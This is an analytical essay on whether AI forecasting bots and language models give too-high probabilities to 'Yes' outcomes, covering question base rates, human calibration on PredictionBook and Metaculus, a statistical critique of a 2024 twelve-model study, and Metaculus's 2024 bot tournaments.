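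Twenty high forecasts can still distinguish a pure "Yes" bias from pure hedging. If a pure "Yes" bias had caused the errors on the low forecasts, about 6 of the 20 high ones would resolve "Yes", compared with 12 under pure hedging. With five high forecasts, the expected number of "Yes" outcomes would be one or two under a pure "Yes" bias and three under pure hedging, so a single surprising event could change the conclusion.

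## Why most forecasting questions resolve "No", and how people forecast them

About 70% of the binary questions in Metaculus's main feed resolve "No". The share was 80% in the platform's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025, which Metaculus calls common in forecasting, and 67% in the spring 2026 tournament. PredictionBook, an older and more casual site where hobbyists record forecasts, had a more even mix of outcomes.

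| Question set | Resolved "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Metaculus bot tournament, second quarter of 2025 | 20% |
| Metaculus, up to late 2019 | 29% |
| Metaculus main feed, as reported in 2025 and 2026 | about 30% |
| Metaculus bot tournament, spring 2026 | 33% |
| PredictionBook, questions answered by less active users | 41% |

The 2025 tournament had roughly 200 binary questions and the 2026 one roughly 170. If the questions were independent, luck would seldom produce a 13-point difference between sets of that size. Because of this difference, a bot that answered 50% to every question would have had a mean gap of +30 points in 2025 and +17 points in 2026. Its "Yes" bias would seem to have fallen by almost half, even though the bot had not changed.

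Prediction markets can show the same imbalance. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) compares markets on whether their creators would achieve their own goals with markets on other subjects. Fewer than half resolved "Yes". Most opened at a default price of 50%, and opening prices were too high by an average of 4.8 points for personal goals and 7.6 points for other subjects. If every market had opened at 50%, those gaps would mean that about 45% of the personal-goal markets and 42% of the others resolved "Yes". Nobody had traded yet, so the gaps come from the site's default price and the mix of outcomes, not from anyone's beliefs.

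### Deadlines, news and the status quo

Most binary questions ask whether something newsworthy will happen by a deadline. Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* gives examples such as a Pakistani military strike on India by Friday, a US bank failure by January 31, and at least 10,000 measles cases in the United States in 2026. It counts 2,821 of these "risk monitoring" markets on the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket. People want to know about these events because they would disrupt normal life, which is also why most of them don't happen in any given week or month.

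Deadlines make "No" even more likely. Suppose an event has a steady 5% chance of happening each month. It then has a 14% chance of happening within three months, and "Yes" becomes more likely than "No" only if the deadline is at least 14 months away. Tournament organisers need questions that resolve within a few months, so they tend to set short deadlines, and even fairly likely developments may not happen in time.

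Questions also usually resolve "No" if nothing changes before the deadline. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the statement that the resolution criteria "have not yet been satisfied". Detailed criteria add more ways for a question to resolve "No". The question about OpenAI's stock-market listing required the company to file an initial registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before March 15. If it had filed on March 16, the question would have resolved "No", even though anyone who had expected a listing soon would have been broadly right.

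Some questions also come in groups where at most one can resolve "Yes", such as those about whether each cardinal would become pope. Splitting a multiple-choice question into one yes-or-no question per option has the same effect.

### How wording reverses the rate

"No" is the more common answer because question writers usually word questions so that "Yes" means an event happens and "No" means it doesn't. "Will a US bank fail by January 31?" could instead be "Will January 31 arrive without a US bank failure?" A coherent forecaster's 5% would then become 95%, and the Brier score would stay the same. Reversing every question in the 2025 tournament would change the base rate of "Yes" from 20% to 80%.

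Authors can also move the rate part of the way. Suppose changes happen in 20% of cases, and the author words a fraction f of the questions so that "Yes" means no change. If the choice of wording has nothing to do with the outcome, then:

expected base rate = 0.2 × (1 − f) + 0.8 × f = 0.2 + 0.6f

Rewording 22% of the questions would be enough to raise the base rate from 20% to 33%, which is the whole difference between the two Metaculus tournaments. There is no evidence that this happened, and a different choice of topics would explain the difference equally well. The difference alone therefore doesn't show that the world had become more eventful.

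When a question is about a quantity, the choice of threshold also affects how likely it is to resolve "Yes". A question about whether there will be at least 10,000 measles cases becomes much more likely to resolve "Yes" if the threshold drops to 1,000, and much less likely if it rises to 100,000. A threshold at the median of a good forecast gives about even odds. Questions written from news reports published after the fact tend to resolve "Yes" too often, because reporters mostly write about things that happened. Programs that generate questions automatically from articles are particularly prone to this bias.

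### How people did on PredictionBook and Metaculus

People have forecast questions of this kind for long enough that their records can show whether they also lean towards "Yes". The PredictionBook record covers 47,548 predictions by 1,846 users on 14,033 questions over about 13 years, but 76 of those users made 68% of the predictions. The site also has no strict resolution criteria, so any user can judge how a question turned out.

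Events happened less often than PredictionBook users expected. Among users who had made fewer than five predictions, events forecast at 80% to 90% happened 50% to 60% of the time. More experienced users did better, but their forecasts were still too high, especially for distant events. The table shows how often events forecast at 20%, 50% and 80% would happen according to straight lines fitted to half of the predictions by users who had made at least 25. The counts are for the whole record.

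| Time from prediction to resolution | Predictions | Forecast 20% | Forecast 50% | Forecast 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 17% | 45% | 74% |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 8% | 35% | 62% |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 9% | 36% | 63% |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 6% | 32% | 58% |

Forecasts were too high on both sides of 50%, so hedging cannot be the whole explanation. The errors grew with the forecast, which suggests some overconfidence on top of a "Yes" bias. In log-odds, the frequencies in the 50% column give an intercept of about −0.2 for the shortest horizon and between −0.55 and −0.75 for the others. These figures are rough. The lines for horizons over a year did not correct the forecasts very well on the other half of the data, and they imply impossible negative frequencies for forecasts near zero.

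Part of the overestimate may come from neglecting base rates. Most of the questions were standalone predictions that something would happen, and a forecaster may be reluctant to give less than 10% to an event that sounds plausible and has years to occur. A few users instead wrote a set of questions covering every possible range of a quantity, such as the price of oil, and the probabilities in each set usually added up to about 100%. The average forecast in such a set has to roughly match the share of "Yes" outcomes, so the overestimate must come mainly from the standalone questions.

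Another explanation is that people who know little about a question start from 50%, when they should start from 30% or 40%. Metaculus once asked whether the thousandth binary question to resolve on the platform would resolve "Yes". At one point the crowd gave this 39%, ten points above the share of questions that had resolved "Yes" up to late 2019, though a single question proves little. On PredictionBook, 50% forecasts made up a smaller share of long-range predictions than of short-range ones, which is weak evidence against this explanation for the long-range errors.

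The increase with time horizon may be an artifact of how the table sorts predictions. It sorts them by how long the question took to resolve, which depends partly on the outcome. A question can resolve "Yes" as soon as the event happens, but it normally can't resolve "No" until the deadline. If 100 questions have a deadline in four years, each with a 40% chance of "Yes" spread evenly over that time, a calibrated forecaster gives them all 40%. About 30 resolve within three years, all of them "Yes". Of the 70 that take longer, only about 10 resolve "Yes", or 14%. The forecasts for that group look 26 percentage points too high, even though the forecaster is calibrated. Sorting by the original deadline would avoid this.

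This kind of sorting could explain some of the trend, but not the overestimate as a whole. It moves early "Yes" outcomes into the group that resolved in under a year, which should make forecasts there look too low, but they were still slightly too high.

On Metaculus, the evidence is the crowd's forecasts on 798 resolved binary questions. With less than a year to go, the crowd's calibration plot was close to the diagonal. At longer horizons it fell below the diagonal, as on PredictionBook. The sorting problem applies here too, and the highest bins held very few questions. More than two years out, the 90% bin held only two, both briefly.

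An index of how far forecasts should move towards or away from 50% instead rates the crowd in these Metaculus forecasts as about 30% underconfident at every horizon. Most of the forecasts were below 50%, and events happened even less often than the crowd expected, so moving the forecasts away from 50% would have improved them. The index can't identify a "Yes" bias, and when most forecasts are low it reports that bias as underconfidence. Relying on a mean gap can lead to the reverse mistake of reading underconfidence as a "Yes" bias.

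### A million forecasts on four platforms

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University, published a much larger analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in October 2026. It covers 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years from Polymarket, Kalshi, Metaculus and Manifold, which uses play money. The questions span twelve domains and horizons from hours to years. According to the abstract, as quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

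That result would be hard to reconcile with a general human lean towards "Yes" as large as PredictionBook suggests for distant events. The calibration is already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the paper. Forecasts improve after that mainly because participants get better at telling the events that will happen from those that won't, which is discrimination rather than calibration.

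The exceptions are in some of the domains that matter most. The platforms overestimated the chances of events related to military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of events related to elections. *The knowability of the future*, the preprint, said that calibration persists across platforms and domains despite systematic biases. The published abstract makes a slightly weaker claim, that calibration persists in "many domains", and mentions over- and underestimation in consequential areas.

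The difference between domains fits the explanation based on deadlines and the status quo. A war, treaty or product launch may not happen, and people seem to overestimate the probability of such changes. Elections normally take place on schedule and produce a winner, so that error is less likely. But hedging towards 50% could produce the same average error if most contracts on military conflict concern unlikely events. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, which analyses 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, found that prices in political markets were too close to 50%. This means long shots are overpriced and favourites underpriced, so a domain's average price could be too high or too low, depending on which it has more of.

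Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that a market can be calibrated but useless. For example, a market could give each team a 50% chance in a sport where every game has one winner and one loser. Decker prefers Brier scores and finds that, by this measure, prediction markets consistently beat every alternative forecast tested except sports gambling odds. The objection matters less for detecting a "Yes" bias, but the example shows how paired contracts can hide one. If the prices for two opposing teams add up to 100%, the average price is 50% and so is the share of "Yes" outcomes, whatever the traders believe. Pooling many such contracts with questions about wars and product launches would dilute a bias that exists only in those questions.

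In markets on personal goals, a lean toward "Yes" appeared as people traded. At the opening, these markets resolved "Yes" 3.0 points more often than other markets at the same price, so they were, if anything, underpriced by comparison. Once trading was under way, they were overpriced by comparison. The evidence for this pattern is weaker when these markets are compared with others by the same creators. One day after creation, that difference was only 1.8 points and not statistically significant. Still, the design is good because comparing the errors on two kinds of question removes whatever the site's default price contributes to both.

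### Using people as a comparison group for models

The same idea works for models, with the forecaster changing instead of the question. If bots and people answer the same questions at about the same time, the base rate drops out of the comparison:

bots' mean gap − people's mean gap = bots' average forecast − people's average forecast

If the bots' forecasts average 38% and the people's 31%, the bots' average is 7 points higher whether 20% or 40% of the questions resolve "Yes", so an unlucky batch of outcomes can't explain the gap. Judging which group was closer to the truth still requires the outcomes, and judging whether the bots leaned towards "Yes" or just hedged more requires looking separately at forecasts above and below 50%.

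Metaculus's tournaments come close to this design. In spring 2026, ten Pro forecasters answered 63 of the binary questions that the bots also faced. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that window, so the bots had access to recent news. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, whereas on public markets a bot that searches the internet may find the current price and copy it, including any error.

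If people and bots both give probabilities that are too high on a set of questions, the reason may be the questions themselves. For example, several may have shared a cause and happened to resolve "No" together, in which case the excess should disappear in the next batch. People and models may instead make the same error, such as giving vivid events too much probability, and then the excess should recur. A shared error would not be surprising, because models learn from human writing, but it would be just as much of a problem for anyone relying on the forecasts.

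If only the bots' forecasts are too high, the questions are a poor explanation, and the cause is probably the models or their prompts. The choice of human forecasters matters, because almost any model would look well calibrated next to PredictionBook's newest users, and Pros are a much harder standard. The topics should also match. Markets were too high on conflict and technology, so the calibration of a million mixed contracts is the wrong benchmark for a bot tournament with many questions on those topics.

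Human forecasts give a rough idea of how large a bias toward "Yes" to expect if bots and people share it. Most tournament questions resolve within a few months. Over horizons of less than a year, the forecasts of PredictionBook's regular users were about 3 to 6 percentage points too high, and those of the Metaculus crowd were close to perfectly calibrated. A bot whose forecasts are 15 points too high both above and below 50% over the same horizon is making an error that these people mostly did not make.

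## The 2024 study of twelve models that reported a "Yes" bias on 31 questions

The claim that language models lean towards "Yes" comes largely from *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), which compared twelve models from 2023 with a human crowd on the same 31 questions. The study mainly tested whether pooling many models' forecasts works as well as pooling many people's, and the lean towards "Yes" was a side finding. The models are out of date, but the argument for a "Yes" bias is still worth checking because it seems to rule out class imbalance as the explanation.

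### The questions, models and prompt

The questions came from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, in which 925 people made at least one forecast. The questions included whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza before 2024, whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 and whether Delhi would seed clouds to make rain. The models ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 2, then among the best available, to small ones such as Mistral-7B. Only three of the twelve could search the internet.

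The researchers put each question to every model three times through a public web page, within 48 hours of the question opening. That would have produced 1,116 forecasts, but technical faults, refusals and a change to the model behind Google's Bard reduced the total to 1,007. The prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster, gave the background and resolution criteria, and asked for reasons on both sides, base rates and a number from 0 to 100. The researchers chose this prompt for its consistent output rather than for accuracy. Unlike the later Metaculus prompt, it did not include a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly.

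For comparison, the researchers recorded the human crowd's median forecast at about the same time. The median of all the models' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the crowd. FutureSearch's *contra papers claiming superhuman ai forecasting* objects that 31 questions are too few to show that the models and the crowd are equally good. The study's equivalence test allowed a difference of 0.081, so a forecaster that always answered 50% would also have counted as equal to the crowd. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and discloses this, but the arithmetic is right, and the published paper concedes that the margin is wide.

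### Why the lean looked like a bias

The median of the 1,007 forecasts was 60% and the mean was 57.35%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved "Yes". Schoenegger and colleagues concluded that the models gave "Yes" higher probabilities than the outcomes justified. They suggested this might be a machine version of acquiescence, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

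The near-even split of outcomes makes this argument much stronger than it would be on a typical question set. A forecaster that hedged towards 50% would normally average between 45%, the share of questions that resolved "Yes", and 50%. Even if it always answered 50%, its average would be only 5 points too high, whereas the models' average was 12 points too high. Imbalance and hedging can therefore explain at most about 5 of the 12 points, which leaves about 7 for a "Yes" bias or luck.

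### Why 1,007 forecasts count as 31 observations

To rule out luck, the paper reports that the mean forecast was significantly above 50%, with t(1006) = 86.20. A t statistic is the distance between an average and a comparison value, divided by the average's standard error. With the reported standard deviation of 20.93 points, the standard error is 20.93/√1007, or 0.66 points. Testing the mean of 57.35 against 50 gives a t of about 11.1, not 86.20. Testing it against 0 gives 87.0, and testing it against 0.5 gives 86.2. The analysis probably compared forecasts written as percentages with a midpoint written as a fraction. The value of 86.20 appears in both the preprint and the published version in *Science Advances*.

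Correcting the slip still gives a t statistic of 11, but the test has two more serious problems. One is that it compares the forecasts with 50% instead of 45%, the share of questions that resolved "Yes".

The test also wrongly treats the 1,007 forecasts as independent. Each question had up to 36 forecasts, all judged against the same outcome. If Bitcoin reaches $40,000, every low forecast on that question turns out too low. Asking another hundred models would make the average forecast more precise but would add no information about how often such events happen. The sample size for a test of calibration is therefore 31, the number of questions.

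With 31 outcomes, the base rate has a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55/31), or about 9 points. The 12-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. Counting every forecast as a separate outcome would shrink the standard error to 1.6 points and make the same gap look like nearly 8 standard errors.

The models' forecasts were somewhat informative, so their errors vary less than the outcomes themselves. Accounting for this lowers the standard error to just under 8 points, but the gap is still only about 1.6 standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual error bars tend to be too narrow on samples this small, and recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 14 out of 31, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 29% to 62%, which includes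 the models' average of 57%.

Four more "Yes" outcomes would have closed the gap, and some questions nearly resolved the other way. For example, Harvard's president resigned on January 2, 2024, two days too late for a question about departures before 2024, while a question about a US import ban on some Apple watches resolved "Yes" because the ban took effect a day before the deadline. Eight of the 31 questions concerned the war in Gaza or its effects on the region, so there were probably fewer than 31 independent outcomes.

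For the main test of accuracy, Schoenegger and colleagues pooled the forecasts for each question into one and reported t(30). They used the larger number only to test for the lean towards "Yes".

### What the forecasts on each question add

Comparing the models with the human crowd on the same questions avoids the problem of having few outcomes. The paper doesn't report the crowd's average forecast, but it can be estimated from the Brier scores that Schoenegger and colleagues list in the preprint for both groups on every question. A score of 0.36, for example, means a forecast of 60% if the question resolved "No" and 40% if it resolved "Yes". The list leaves out the outcomes, but most are public knowledge, and filling them in gives 14 "Yes" outcomes, the same as the paper's total.

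On this reconstruction, the models' pooled forecasts average about 58% and the crowd's about 44%, which is close to the base rate. The difference between the models and the crowd is roughly 15 points, with a standard error of about 4. This is much better evidence of a lean toward "Yes" than the paper's own test, because it doesn't depend on how many of the 31 events happened.

The same reconstruction shows where the models' forecasts were too high.

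| Models' pooled forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Resolved "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 7 | 38% | 0 |
| 50% to 60% | 9 | 59% | 0 |
| Above 60% | 15 | 68% | 14 |

The models were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones than their probabilities suggest. Their forecasts were compressed towards a point slightly above 60% rather than towards 50%, so the models were hedging but also had a real bias towards "Yes".

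This pattern is only suggestive, because it depends on a small difference between forecasts of 60% and 65%. An ordinary bin from 60% up to 70% would hide it, since 10 of the 18 questions in that bin (56%) resolved "Yes", not far from the average forecast of 63%. Schoenegger (2024) published the study's data files in *LLM Crowd Forecasting*, so anyone can check these approximate figures.

### The calibration of each model

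The paper also gives a calibration index for each model, which is the reliability term of the Brier score, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| GPT-4 with Bing search | 0.16 | 0.088 |
| Bard (PaLM 2) | 0.19 | 0.071 |
| Falcon-180B | 0.21 | 0.027 |
| Claude 2 | 0.21 | 0.082 |
| Solar-0-70B | 0.22 | 0.081 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.23 | 0.068 |
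| Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 0.080 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.24 | 0.055 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.106 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.25 | 0.071 |
| Coral | 0.38 | 0.212 |
| All models pooled | 0.20 | 0.041 |

Schoenegger and colleagues describe most of the models as poorly calibrated and the pooled forecast as overconfident. By overconfidence they mean forecasts that are higher than the share of events that happened. This is the same lean towards "Yes", so it is not separate evidence for it.

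The index squares each bin's distance from the diagonal, so it can't show whether a model's forecasts were too high, too low or too close to 50%. Chance also raises the index. With 31 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score roughly 0.035 if its forecasts were spread over five bins and 0.07 if over ten. Nine of the twelve models scored between 0.055 and 0.088, so much of their apparent miscalibration could be due to chance. Coral is a clear exception, and its Brier score is also far worse than it would have been had it answered 50% every time.

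GPT-4 had the best Brier score but a middling calibration index, and Falcon, which had the best calibration index, had a middling Brier score. The calibration ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model's forecasts were most useful.

### Showing the models the crowd's forecast

In a second study, the researchers gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 the same 31 questions with a longer prompt, which explained calibration and warned against underconfidence and overconfidence. Each model gave a range of probabilities, then saw the human crowd's median and could revise its answer. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. The models revised their answers more when their first answers were further from the crowd's median. However, averaging a model's first answer with the crowd's median gave a better score than the model's revision.

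If the models leaned towards "Yes" and the crowd did not, seeing the crowd's forecast should have reduced the lean. The paper doesn't report the average forecast before and after, so we don't know by how much. A smaller lean is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because an excess of 12 points on every question adds only about 0.015 to a Brier score, which is half of GPT-4's improvement and about a fifth of Claude 2's. The crowd's median must have carried other information, such as recent news that neither model could look up. The comparison with simple averaging also treats a model's three answers to each question as independent, so its significance is overstated too.

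### What the design could not show

The study didn't include reversed versions of its questions, so it can't show whether the wording caused the lean toward "Yes". Suppose a model gives 60% to "Will Bitcoin reach $40,000 before January 1?" If it then gives 40% to "Will Bitcoin stay below $40,000 until January 1?", both answers put the chance of reaching $40,000 at 60%. If it gives 60% to both questions, it is favouring "Yes" regardless of content, which is called acquiescence. Later experiments have tested newer models with reversed questions.

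Three questions in the set hint at the second possibility. Most of the questions were about whether something would change, but these were about whether an incumbent would keep an office or seat: Mike Johnson as Speaker of the US House, George Weah as president of Liberia, and the Conservatives in a British by-election. According to the reconstruction above, the models gave these outcomes probabilities of 65%, 60% and 60%, close to their usual answer to questions about change. Three questions are too few to settle the matter, and an uninformed model might reasonably give an incumbent 60%.

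Lack of information is another possible cause. Nine of the models had no access to news, and a model with little information about a question has to start from a guess at how often such events happen. If that guess is 60%, its forecasts will be too high on this set, whatever the wording. Research outside forecasting also gives reason to doubt that acquiescence is general. Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models answering English questions leaned towards "No", and *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction of the bias depends on the model.

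### How many questions a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to detect a difference between two models. It also works for the gap between forecasts and outcomes:

questions needed = 7.85 × variance / gap²

The gap is expressed as a fraction, so 10 percentage points is 0.1. The variance measures how much the difference between the two quantities being compared varies from question to question. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap.

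| Comparison | Variance | To detect 10 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative forecasts against outcomes | 0.25 | 196 questions | 785 questions |
| Forecasts as accurate as the pooled models' against outcomes | 0.18 | 141 | 565 |
| Pooled models' forecasts against the crowd's | 0.046 | 36 | 144 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. Comparing models with people takes about a quarter as many questions as comparing models with outcomes, because two forecasts of the same event differ much less than a forecast and a result of 0% or 100%. The last row uses the reconstructed forecasts, so its numbers are approximate. Its comparison can show that models give higher probabilities than people, but not that those probabilities are too high.

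Asking each model the same questions again does not make up for having few questions. Miller shows that repeated answers reduce only the random variation in a model's own output, and that treating them as independent observations gives the wrong standard error. In one reading test, many questions shared a passage of text, and accounting for this tripled the standard error.

A study with 31 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between forecasts and outcomes only if the gap is at least 21 to 25 points. If the models' true gap was 12 points, a study of this size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. A tournament with 200 binary questions, about as many as Metaculus's bot tournament had in the second quarter of 2025, can detect a 10-point gap but would usually miss a 5-point gap.

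## Calibration plots of bots and expert forecasters in Metaculus's 2024 tournaments

Metaculus held its first two tournaments for bots in the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Both had far more questions than the study of twelve models, and a team of Pros also forecast some of them. The bots ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now obsolete. The Pros still beat the bots in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, but in Wilson's summer results the gap between the best bots and the Pros was too small to distinguish from luck. The 2024 tournaments are still a useful test case because Metaculus first described the bots' calibration plot as showing a bias towards "Yes" and later as showing underconfidence.

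### The shared questions

All questions in both tournaments were binary. In the third quarter, each question stayed open to the bots for 24 hours, and only a bot's last forecast counted. Metaculus paid ten Pros to answer some of the same questions in a separate, private project, so within each quarter the Pros and the bots faced the same mix of "Yes" and "No" outcomes. Metaculus hid all forecasts while a question was open, so neither group could copy the other.

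| | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Bots entered | 55 | 44 |
| Shared questions, after weighting | 113 | 96 |
| Bot forecast used | median of nine top bots | the single top bot |
| Base rate | roughly 25% (estimated) | about 33% |
| Bots' score relative to Pros | −11.3 | −8.9 |
| Discrimination, Pros | 36 points | 44 points |
| Discrimination, bots | 21 points | 26 points |

Many questions were related, such as those about different thresholds for the same number, so Metaculus gave each question in a group of N related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1). Three related questions therefore count as 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. The unweighted counts are higher. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, counts 157 third-quarter questions with Pro forecasts, and the fourth quarter had 122. The calibration plots are unweighted, so they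 contain less independent evidence than plots of the same number of unrelated questions would.

The base rate for the fourth quarter comes from Metaculus, which counted about twice as many "No" outcomes as "Yes" outcomes. Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, the analysis of the third quarter, gives no base rate but does allow an estimate. The Pros' forecasts averaged slightly over 50% on questions that resolved "Yes" and 36 points less on those that resolved "No". If their overall average matched the base rate, then:

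base rate = (average on "Yes" questions − discrimination) / (1 − discrimination)

An average of 51% to 55% on the "Yes" questions gives a base rate of 23% to 30%. If the Pros' forecasts were a little too high overall, the base rate was lower than that.

### The third-quarter plots

Liptay sorted the Pros' forecasts into five equal groups, from lowest to highest. The lowest group was at 2%, and none of those events happened. The highest was at 83%, and 72% of those events happened. That 11-point shortfall is weak evidence of miscalibration. Each group has only about 31 of the 157 questions, so a calibrated forecaster would have a shortfall at least that large about 7% of the time, or more often if the questions are related.

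The bots' curve lay noticeably below the diagonal. When they forecast 29%, the event happened 12% of the time. Liptay calls this a "positive bias" and suggests a correction that would lower a forecast of 30% to 20%. If the point at 29% also represents a fifth of the questions, a calibrated forecaster would see so few "Yes" outcomes only about 3% of the time. Some of the shortfall may still be luck, because both of the Pros' published points lie below the diagonal too, and a run of unexpected "No" outcomes would have lowered both curves. The suggested correction seems suitably cautious, because it moves forecasts only about half as far, in log-odds, as the point at 29% implies.

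The bots also stayed closer to 50% than the Pros did. The Pros made forecasts below 2% and above 90%, while the bots made far fewer forecasts below 20%. The bots' average forecast was only 21 points higher on questions that resolved "Yes" than on those that resolved "No", so they were much worse than the Pros at telling the two apart.

### Two explanations for the missing low forecasts

A "Yes" bias would make low forecasts rare, because it raises every forecast. Hedging would too, because it moves forecasts towards 50%. The bots' point at 29% fits either explanation, because in the logistic equation both a = −1.10 with b = 1 and a = 0 with b = 2.2 turn 29% into 12%.

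The two explanations predict opposite errors for forecasts above 50%. Events forecast at 70% would happen about 44% of the time if a "Yes" bias of that size were the only fault, and about 87% of the time if hedging were.

The upper part of the bots' plot fits a "Yes" bias better than hedging. Liptay describes the curve as below the diagonal and makes no exception for high forecasts. The bots had also forecast between 70% and 75% on the five questions where they lost most to the Pros, and all five resolved "No". These questions were picked as the worst cases after the outcomes were known, so they can't show how often such forecasts failed. But under pure hedging, only about one in ten forecasts in that range would resolve "No", so the bots would have needed nearly 50 of them, almost a third of all the shared questions, to produce five failures. Under a pure "Yes" bias, about nine would be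 enough.

The shortage of very high forecasts is harder to explain with a "Yes" bias, which should push forecasts for likely events even higher. Hedging would explain it, and so would a lack of information, since a forecaster that knows little should seldom be confident in either direction. The bots most plausibly had a "Yes" bias and also hedged, lacked information, or both. When Metaculus published its fourth-quarter results, it said that the third-quarter bots had appeared underconfident and did not repeat the earlier description of a positive bias, though each description fits part of the plot.

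### A system that rarely gave low probabilities

Another 2024 system had a similar shortage of low forecasts, but its calibration plot is clearer evidence of hedging. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which was built on GPT-4. It searched for news, summarised the most relevant articles and combined six forecasts, three from GPT-4 and three from a version fine-tuned on forecasts that had beaten the human crowd. On 914 binary questions from five platforms, its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd.

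The system was well calibrated on the whole. On an earlier set of 840 questions, most of the remaining error was underconfidence at both ends: events with forecasts near 0% happened less often than forecast, and events with forecasts near 100% happened more often. A "Yes" bias would have made the forecasts near 100% too high. Two standard recalibration methods, binning and isotonic regression, brought no improvement, so the underconfidence was probably mild overall. Training may partly explain this calibration, because Halawi and colleagues averaged the forecasts used for fine-tuning with the crowd's and discarded any that were more than 15 points from the crowd's.

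The paper also reports a root-mean-square calibration error of 0.42 for the system and 0.38 for the crowd. Calibration errors that large would mean that the forecasts in a typical bin were about 40 percentage points off, which can't be true of forecasters whose plots lie near the diagonal. The figures nearly match the square roots of the two Brier scores, 0.423 and 0.386, so they probably measure total error rather than calibration.

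Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the models to hedge. They also say that the models avoid probabilities below about 5% even when the evidence supports them. Their example is a question on whether Kevin McCarthy would resign from the US House of Representatives by November 30, 2023. On the last day, the system had articles saying that he had announced nothing, and the crowd's forecast was 1%. The system gave 20%, reasoning that the probability "should not be excessively confident in either direction".

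That sounds like hedging, but the model may also have failed to take the date into account. Its reasoning allows that McCarthy's decision might extend beyond the deadline, as if the deadline were still some way off. Neglecting the date can produce an apparent "Yes" bias by itself. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over two months. If it hasn't happened after one month, the chance that it will happen in the second is 10/90, or about 11%. A model's forecast of 20% would have been right at the start but is now too high. Halawi and colleagues collected forecasts at up to five dates per question and left out any date after the question had resolved, so their later dates contain many questions about events that could already have happened but hadn't. On the earlier set of questions, the system did better than the crowd at the first three dates but worse at the last two.

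The shortage of extreme forecasts hurt the system's accuracy when the answer was fairly clear. About half of the test forecasts were made when the crowd was between 30% and 70%, and on these the system and the crowd had nearly equal Brier scores, 0.238 and 0.240. The overall averages imply scores of roughly 0.12 for the system and 0.05 for the crowd on the other half, so nearly all of the crowd's advantage came from questions on which people were confident.

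### The fourth quarter

The fourth-quarter comparison included only one bot, built by Phil Godzin, a software engineer. The bot queried GPT-4o three times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet five times, dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the rest. In the prompt, Godzin told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and that 35% of Metaculus questions resolve "Yes".

Both this bot and the Pros were well calibrated. The bot's lowest fifth of forecasts averaged 7% and its highest fifth 76%, compared with 2% and 87% for the Pros. The bot's forecasts averaged 50% on questions that resolved "Yes" and 24% on those that resolved "No". One third of the questions resolved "Yes", so its overall average of about 33% was approximately equal to the base rate.

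The improvement fits the explanation that the third-quarter bots leaned towards "Yes" because they expected the wrong mix of outcomes, since this bot's prompt gave it nearly the right mix. But the comparison between quarters can't establish this, because Metaculus chose this bot for its good results on other questions, while the third-quarter figures came from a median of nine bots. Metaculus also deliberately asked more uncertain questions in the fourth quarter, which left fewer chances to test whether a bot would give a very low forecast when it should.

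The bot's largest disagreements with the Pros had also changed direction. On the five questions where it lost most to them and the five where it gained most, its forecasts were always lower than theirs, averaging 21% against 75%. It lost on the five questions that resolved "Yes" and gained on the five that resolved "No". On one of the gains, the bot gave a 3% chance that Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of 2024, while the Pros gave 72%. The bot's forecast was apparently based on a value of $1.2 trillion for Nvidia, when the true figure was about $3.6 trillion, but it outscored the Pros because the question resolved "No".

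### How a calibrated forecaster can still do badly

The Pros' advantage in the fourth quarter came from discrimination, which was 44 points for them and 26 for the bot. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, discrimination and the base rate determine the Brier score:

Brier score = base rate × (1 − base rate) × (1 − discrimination)

The formula holds because the variance of calibrated forecasts equals their covariance with the outcomes, which is base rate × (1 − base rate) × discrimination. That variance is the resolution term, which lowers the score.

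| Calibrated forecaster, base rate one third | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers 33% every time | 0 | 0.222 |
| As informed as the top bot | 26 points | 0.164 |
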